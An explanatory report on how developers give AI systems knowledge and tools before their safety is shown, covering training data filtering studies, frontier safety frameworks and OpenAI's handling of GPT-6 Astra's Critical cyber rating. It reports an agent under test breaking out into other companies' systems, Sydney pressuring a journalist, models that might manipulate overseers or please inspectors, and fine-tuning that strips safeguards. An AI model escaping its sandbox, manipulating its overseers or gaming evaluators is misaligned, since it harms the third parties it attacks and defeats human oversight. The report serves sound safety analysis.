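# Giving AI systems knowledge and tools before their safety is established: how developers decide, and how well safeguards have worked

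## What is given to an AI system before it is shown to be safe?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train models that are among the most capable. The first widely used models only answered questions. Many now work as agents, which means that someone gives them tools and lets them act over many steps towards a goal.

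Two kinds of access affect what a model can do. Knowledge access is the information available to it, from its training data or from sources it can look up while working. Tool access is the set of actions it can take, such as running code, using the internet, logging in to services or instructing other agents. Each lets the model do more with the other. A model trained on many computer security texts but unable to run programs can only advise a person, while the same model with a command line can test techniques itself.

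A safeguard is any technical or institutional measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as filtering its training data or giving a board a veto. No developer can yet prove in advance that its safeguards will work. Engineers can look at every part of a trained model and still not understand how it works, as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Developers therefore have to rely on tests and restrictions, which they often apply after the model has learned a great deal. The oversight gap is the time or setting in which a system already has knowledge and tools, but the checks meant to govern them are absent or untested.

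### From training data to public release

The first thing a developer gives an AI system is training data, which includes web pages, books and computer code. The choice of data determines most of what the model will know. Some developers filter out dangerous material before training starts, which is the earliest check on the model's knowledge.

Pretraining turns the data into a model. Software makes an enormous number of small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the Senate had 175 billion parameters and had learned from several hundred billion words. Engineers choose the text but not what the model learns from it, which they find out only by testing afterwards. A model has no tools during pretraining, but the machines that train it are usually connected to the internet because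 most developers rent them from cloud companies, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) point out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*

Further training makes the model usable. For ChatGPT, in Russell's account, paid people worked in pairs to write many thousands of conversations, one playing the user and the other the machine, and the model learned to answer in the same way. Thousands of people then ranked possible answers for accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper topics. The system derived a measure of quality from these rankings and used it to improve its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Russell told the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2023 that this amounts to saying "Bad Dog" and hoping that the dog improves. The method also acts as a safeguard, because it makes dangerous answers rarer, but it does not eliminate them.

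Developers train agents by setting them programming and research tasks and rewarding success, which requires the model to run code. A model therefore tends to get its first tools during training, before anyone has finished testing what it can do. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from outside systems. Yudkowsky and Soares write that limits on what a model's code can do regularly fail. Their evidence concerns products and the software around them, so it applies only indirectly to training sandboxes. It includes a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models.

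The capability evaluation comes next. It tests what a model can do, often with some safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide an ability. Most frontier developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer later describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. Testing an agent properly requires giving it tools before it has been shown to be safe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent under test had broken into other companies' systems.

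In internal deployment, a company uses its own model for real work, often before releasing it. The model may have access to things that no customer could offer, such as the company's source code, unpublished research and large computing clusters. The company does its own checks. Staff review some of the model's work, and some companies use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

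In a limited release, selected customers get the model and connect it to their own files and systems. The developer can vet these customers, watch what they do and cut them off. It can also run a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones. Public release extends access to anyone with an account, and usually to other companies' software, which sends the model requests through an application programming interface (API). Classifiers still work if the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer also cannot recall it.

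In practice, the order is less strict than described here. Developers can test partly trained versions, and staff can start using a model while its evaluations are still running.

### Tegmark's list

Concern about giving AI systems knowledge and tools before they are shown to be safe predates chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, people who doubted that advanced AI was dangerous used to say nobody would be foolish enough to give it much freedom. These people said its builders would keep it physically and digitally isolated and let it deal only with trained, suspicious gatekeepers.

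By 2023 the box had become a joke among safety researchers. Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay that *TIME* published on 25 April, drew up a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. His list had four items:

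- Don't teach it to code, because that helps an AI improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and nothing about manipulating them or gaining power.
- Don't give it a public API, because bad actors could then build it into their own programs.
- Don't start an arms race, because that leads everyone to put speed ahead of safety.

Tegmark wrote that industry had violated every rule on the list, which he offered as a summary of past conventional wisdom. Companies had never signed it as a code, so he was accusing them of imprudence rather than of breaking promises.

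ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, could already write programs. It was connected to the web on 23 March 2023, according to the actor and commentator George Takei in *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*. He also names Shopify, Snapchat and Duolingo among the early products built on OpenAI's technology. Google had responded with its Bard chatbot, and the Chinese company Baidu with Ernie.

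The API gave more people access to GPT-4, and it meant that OpenAI no longer decided alone which tools the model had. An outside project called Auto-GPT added software that let GPT-4 carry out several steps without waiting for a person. Somebody soon told a system of this kind to destroy humanity, and it searched the web for weapons. Russell testified that by July 2023 AI systems could send email, post on social media, buy goods and services online and hire people to do things for them.

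### Russell's advice on human psychology

Twelve days before the essay, Tegmark gave a slightly different list in *The Case for Halting AI Development*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (2023). The first two items were code and the internet. He credited the third to Russell, who he said had argued "for a while" that nobody should teach an AI about human psychology or how to manipulate people. In the transcript *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark says he would let a system learn all it needs to cure cancer but would keep it away from Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. The fear is that a system with a good understanding of human weaknesses could persuade the people controlling it to abandon their precautions.

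This is a paraphrase from memory, and Russell's own writing is hard to reconcile with a flat ban. His 2022 essay *If We Succeed* proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing what people do. A machine that took every human move as perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose. To avoid such errors, Russell writes, the machine needs some psychology, because it must take into account how human minds actually work. His hopes for control depend on this scheme, because a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Russell does share the worry behind the advice. He notes in the essay that preferences change with experience, and that a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

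Russell's Senate testimony is closer to what Tegmark reported. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and human writers have aims, such as persuading, selling, winning office or getting someone to marry them. Russell thought it reasonable to expect models to pick up such aims as "modes" that a turn in the conversation could activate. His example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, which spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. One conversation is weak evidence that a model has internal goals, and Russell conceded in the World Economic Forum interview that other explanations were possible.

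In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, with people inspecting its plans before anything is built. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about its inspectors, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may produce plans that please the inspectors but serve the city badly, so their approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good. The argument also applies to most safety tests, because people judge their results.

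Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that a machine with no model of people is hard to use, because somebody must specify every task completely. They also noted that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. They suggested that training in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to produce models of people than training on human text and video. Frontier developers trained their systems on human text, so they gave them knowledge of people at the first stage of development, long before any decision about release. The training data covers a large share of the web, including the literature on cognitive bias and many examples of salesmanship and fraud.

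### Why developers gave the access anyway

Developers give AI systems knowledge and tools before establishing their safety largely because this makes the systems more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI whose computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be "safe, but useless". They add that a single human gatekeeper would not help much, because a person who carries out an AI's designs without understanding them gives it a way to act in the world. They are writing about superhuman AI. The dilemma is less stark for weaker models, which can usefully summarise documents or suggest code without a bank login or an open internet connection, so their developers had intermediate choices.

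The prospect of revenue encouraged developers to give AI systems more knowledge and tools. An assistant that can read a customer's email and browse the web makes more money than one that cannot, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that Microsoft and Apple were already bundling such assistants with their products.

Competition also affects these decisions. Tegmark believed that the heads of the AI companies meant well, but that commercial and geopolitical pressure made restraint very hard and "No player can pause alone." Governments face the same pressure. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump was asked about controls and said he did not want restrictions to leave the United States second to China, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. Tegmark, a guest on the programme, called the China argument a red herring. He said that Beijing would not tolerate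 a company that might build something able to overthrow it, and that it had already cracked down harder on its own firms than Washington had.

Developers also argue that early release can make AI safer. In the version that Fridman put to Tegmark and credited to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, developers should release often while the systems are still fairly weak, learn from what goes wrong, and halt when signs of human-level intelligence appear. Public use does expose faults that testing has missed or let through. Sydney's declarations of love came to light in a conversation with a journalist, and Microsoft responded by capping every conversation at five prompts. ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts became notorious after two lawyers cited fictitious cases in court and after it falsely described an Australian mayor as having been convicted of bribery. Developers learned from these failures,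 but the lawyers paid a fine and the mayor had not agreed to any of it. Russell complained to the World Economic Forum that companies were releasing systems they did not understand "onto hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people".

The plan also has the weakness that it relies on a company to recognise when to stop and then to stop. According to the argument from competition, no company can do this without falling too far behind its rivals.

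### Whether access can be taken back

Early release would be easier to defend if developers could readily reverse it. Microsoft's cap shows that they sometimes can, because the company ran the service and could change the rules for everyone at once. Reversal gets harder as people come to rely on a system. Russell told the Senate that millions of people already depended on chatbots as their main emotional contact, which left them vulnerable to any software update that changed the character they knew. A business that has built its product on an API also has reasons to object to a reversal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same dependence across the whole economy, with AI integrated so deeply for profit that people cannot monitor what it does.

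Dependence also leads to new models being given the permissions that earlier ones had. Russell said in 2023 that he was not too concerned about GPT-4 going rogue, partly because language models were bad at long-term planning. By Tegmark's account, the OpenAI agent of 2026 worked on a single task for four and a half days before it got out. A customer who connected the earlier kind of model to company email will expect to connect the later kind too, even though that access was judged acceptable for a much weaker system.

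Russell and Tegmark would both put the burden of proof on developers. Makers of aircraft and medicines must show that a product meets safety standards before they sell it, and Russell thinks a developer who cannot do the same should not release the system. He acknowledged to the Senate that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival. For the meantime he proposed minimum rules, including bans on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, which he called necessary but not sufficient. After the OpenAI incident, Tegmark again asked for standards that companies must meet before release. OpenAI had launched that experimental agent internally, so a rule that applied only when a system is sold would not have covered it. In his testimony, Russell also raised the possibility of registering large training runs, which would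 involve a regulator at the second stage instead of the last.

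## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of training?

Developers can limit a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject by removing documents about it from the training data, a method called pretraining data filtering. Its appeal is that most later safeguards leave the knowledge in place. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its answers but removes little of what it has learned, so anyone who gets past the refusals can still get the information. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which alters a finished model to suppress a subject. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen text. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), current unlearning methods fail after a little fine-tuning.

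### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter in unusual detail. Their team came from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons and was otherwise normal, and they worked in five steps:

1. They took 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons and had a language model list the key terms in them.
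2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to count, and the program kept them without further checks.
3. A small classifier, screening documents in this case and not users' requests, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program discarded documents that scored above a chosen threshold.
4. The team made up the lost volume with other text, so that every model trained on the same amount.
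5. They trained new models from scratch on what was left.

A filter's threshold and number of checks determine how much harmless material it also removes. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. Its stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the search had flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase, which used more specialised text. A weaker version added the classifier in the final phase only, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents and cut the share removed to 4.96%.

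Filtering takes little computation compared with training. The classifier used less than 1% as much, and the whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the study, notes that the main run needed no large language model, only text searches and the small classifier. Testing whether a filter works takes far more computation, because researchers must train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data.

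### Scores close to guessing

The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They differed only in their data, so the team could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions concern topics close to biological weapons, but the answers are harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%. The team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so a model could do well with very little knowledge of the subject. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presented each option separately and checked which one the model rated most probable.

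On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but a rival method called circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. The team also tested general ability with exam questions in school and college biology and in 53 subjects outside biology, and with tests of common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. They found no overall loss outside biology and only minor effects on general ability as a whole.

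These were weak models. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on WMDP-Bio, and never turned any of the models into a chatbot. The test also covers only factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more.

The filter's main advantage was that it made the knowledge harder to put back. The team fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, writes that scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles did not change what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology.

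Training for 10,000 steps is a small obstacle in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They assume that the run fully restores the filtered knowledge. O'Brien's team did not observe a full recovery, but concedes that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. An attacker may have more trouble finding the right text. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and text about real weapons would probably be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute.

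The team also tried teaching models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspected that even wrong biology had made the models better at guessing.

Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien's team suggests that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge.

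### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2025, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained new models after removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data. They reported that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge "by 33% relative" to a random baseline. The test again used four-option WMDP questions.

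| | Accuracy | Points above the 25% from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 33.7% | 8.7 |
| With filtering | 30.8% | 5.8 |
| Drop in points | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Drop as a share of the unfiltered figure | 9% | 33% |

The 33% is the drop in the right-hand column. Chen and colleagues subtract 25, the score expected from random guessing, from each model's accuracy. This leaves 8.7 for the unfiltered model and 5.8 for the filtered one, which is about one-third lower. In absolute terms, the filtered model gave about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. If each model had learned some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered one had learned about 12 in every 100 and the filtered one about 8.

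A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so subtracting that score is reasonable. But the result is imprecise when scores are this close to guessing. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, and at the edges of those margins the reduction ranges from 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also knew very little about the subject, so the experiment shows that filtering can remove some knowledge from a weak model but is a poor guide to how much it would remove from a frontier model.

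Chen's team also found it hard to judge a filter without training a model on its output. They compared six ways of flagging documents, using artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions. But when the team used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

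OpenAI's result was more discouraging. According to its report *gpt-oss*, OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, to stop refusing, then compared the two on biology tests. They expected o4-mini to do better, but gpt-oss did about as well, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

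This comparison is better evidence about halving the data on a subject than about removing it, because half of a large biology collection can still teach a model a great deal. The two models also differed in other ways, unlike the matched models that O'Brien's and Chen's teams trained. Wallace's team saw a possible benefit in the result, because an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data if the amount matters so little.

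### Do larger models work out what was left out?

Frontier models are far larger than any model in the experiments by O'Brien and Chen, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective with size. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to remove, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared filtering out individual tokens with filtering out whole documents. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For the model trained without medical documents, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

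Maiwald's team found the same trend in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The larger the model, the more filtering hurt its performance on viral proteins. Performance on other proteins stayed about the same. Most of the effect came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid the effect. Recovery took more computation for larger models, but even the most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79.

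In both studies, the gap grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster than filtered ones, not because filtered models got worse. Models that had never trained on a viral protein still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as their size increased, gaining about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did. They had evidently learned something from other proteins that also applied to viruses.

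Readers of O'Brien's 2025 summary raised a more general form of this objection. One argued that a model that knows chemistry and physics might reconstruct what the filter had removed, and that preventing this would mean removing general science or weakening the model's ability to reason. The same reader acknowledged that models at the time were bad at such reconstruction. In autumn 2026, O'Brien himself wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a while but would not hold up as models became more capable. The studies of scale do not settle whether he is right, because they mostly measured how well small models predict text or answer short questions, whereas a capable agent can reason about a problem for hours.

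### When the model can look things up

Search is a simpler way around a filter, because a filtered model can still read and apply information it didn't learn in training. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. A filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary.

An agent with an internet connection can look up whatever the web contains on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Wallace's team gave gpt-oss a web browser when they tried to bring out its most dangerous abilities, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. A developer that wants to keep dangerous knowledge from a model therefore has to limit its access to tools as well as filter its training data.

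Adding circuit breaking helped because it made models bad at using hazardous text in a prompt, even when that text contained the answer. But no combination of defences that O'Brien's team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such text.

In 2025 the team played down the problem of search, arguing that a person who can find the information has little need for a model. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument, which he thinks relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time. He points out that he can program but still gets a lot of help from agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right papers could still benefit from an agent that reads them and acts on them.

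A company that keeps control of its model can use this weakness. The team suggests leaving dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, out of the model and keeping it in a database that only trusted users can search. The developer could then cut off a user's access without retraining the model. This works only for facts that untrusted users' agents cannot find elsewhere.

### The cost to science and programming

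A filter strong enough to remove much of the dangerous knowledge can also remove knowledge that people want. Chen's team found that overly aggressive filtering did the most damage to chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the weapons material. A threshold that caused no significant loss reduced accuracy on harmful questions by only 2.9 points. Rathi and Radford's filter slightly reduced scores in biology, which they wanted to keep, and had no effect on more distant subjects.

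The loss was severe in medicine itself. One of the filtered models, asked about a red eye, replied that it could result from "a combination of factors such as a red eye". The experiment was meant to remove medical knowledge, but it shows what a doctor or patient would lose if a developer decided that a whole field was too dangerous to teach. Virology presents the same problem, since the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a pathogen.

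Part of the damage comes from discarding long documents that contain only a few dangerous sentences. But keeping those documents may be enough to teach the model the dangerous material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Removing only the dangerous tokens deals with both problems, and it did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. This method requires a classifier that uses context, because a word like "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program.

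Filtering might also make refusals less reliable, since a model could fail to recognise a subject it has never encountered. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

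Programming is an even harder case than biology, because developers earn much of their money from models that code, and finding a flaw in software takes many of the same skills as fixing one. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to separate these skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material on hacking from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor.

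This is by far the largest model discussed here. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage that follows the bulk of pretraining, and from reinforcement learning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' sizes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3. If so, it would have kept whatever that base had already learned about hacking. The result shows how much a developer can achieve by filtering late in training, but not what filtering all the training data would do for a model this size.

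Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a way to train one model that can be offered with or without knowledge of a sensitive subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a small added compartment in each layer for every such subject. Training on virology text changes only the virology compartments, which the developer can later delete or keep for a vetted laboratory. Filtering the training data would require two training runs to produce those two versions, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls prohibitively expensive for a frontier model.

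The researchers used compartments for four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Any combination could be deleted, so one training run gave them 16 possible versions of the model. Deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning. They tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters and measured only text prediction. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for compartments or filters to separate.

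### Which developers filter

Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, write that most frontier developers do some basic filtering of training data for safety. Developers of biological models also filter their data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

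Outsiders can seldom tell how much any of this achieves. O'Brien's team looked at statements by several frontier developers, including Anthropic, and found no precise details of what the companies had removed, how much, by what method or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the team's study, told Fortune that large companies have the money for such work (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. She said they keep quiet about training data because of competition and copyright.

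O'Brien now worries that his study gave "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies treat the method as a robust solution. He gives Moonshot as an example of the risk. According to headlines, Moonshot had curbed its model's hacking ability, but the company's own figures showed a fairly weak effect. O'Brien thinks developers of open-weight models need a way to stop a model from learning dangerous material later, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and that nobody yet knows how.

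## How do developers decide that a model is safe enough to release?

Filtering removes only part of what a model knows about dangerous subjects, so developers must decide whether a model that keeps some dangerous abilities is safe enough to release. Most do so under a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, although laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on these frameworks.

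A framework is a conditional promise not to go ahead with a dangerously capable model until certain safeguards are in place.

### From a named harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, if nobody could have done the same damage with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities met these conditions: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI handles it under other policies.

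Each kind of ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it greatly increases an existing danger, for example by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

OpenAI then tests for the ability, mostly with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. It can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses.

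If the model has reached a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. The board of directors can reverse it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review it.

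An error early in this process affects everything after it. If the tests miss an ability, the company will not look for safeguards against it.

### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its framework and Anthropic's have the same basic structure as OpenAI's, but they differ in what they cover and when they require safeguards.

| | Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
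|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
| When safeguards are due | Existing protections stay in place; stronger ones depend largely on what rivals do | Before release at High; during development at Critical | Before public release; for automated AI research, also before large-scale internal deployment |
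| Who decides | Management, with a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing compliance | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in some cases | The board of directors | No separate body specified |

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, must both approve its risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with its rivals'. Among the three frameworks, this requirement comes closest to an outside veto.

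The gap on cyberattacks turned out to matter most, because Anthropic had no formal threshold for the ability that led OpenAI to give a model its highest rating. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment. As Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 dropped even that. There is no mention of restoring it in Anthropic's notes on later versions up to 3.3.

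The frameworks also differ in how much they cover before release. OpenAI's 2025 rules required some safeguards during development even at High, such as security controls to prevent theft of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, goes further and describes safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

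OpenAI's advisers cannot block a release, because the company's leaders can accept the remaining risk or decide without consulting them. The title of a paper by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, is a fair reading of the company's formal powers, but it does not predict how the company will use them. The first real test at the Critical level came in the summer of 2026.

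### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks that use them (exploits), or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI had not yet written those standards. It had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, criticised this gap at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

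OpenAI still had not updated the framework when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Other work on the model continued, so it is debatable whether this counted as halting development under OpenAI's own rule.

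OpenAI began a broader pause after the July break-in, whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's training, although Astra had not been involved in the break-in. The company also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach than the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of that framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI was therefore working out its standards for Critical models while applying them to the first one.

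The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

#### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence, including ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript code. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of these flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

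OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, although the browser version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

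Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for Sol. The successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. On a separate set of ten long attack tasks, Astra succeeded at least once on nine and Sol on six. Astra's average success rate on these tasks was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's.

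The framework's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts had shown success on two. Deciding how many systems are enough, and how well protected each must be, requires judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, even though a Critical rating brought costs and delay.

#### The safeguards that justified release

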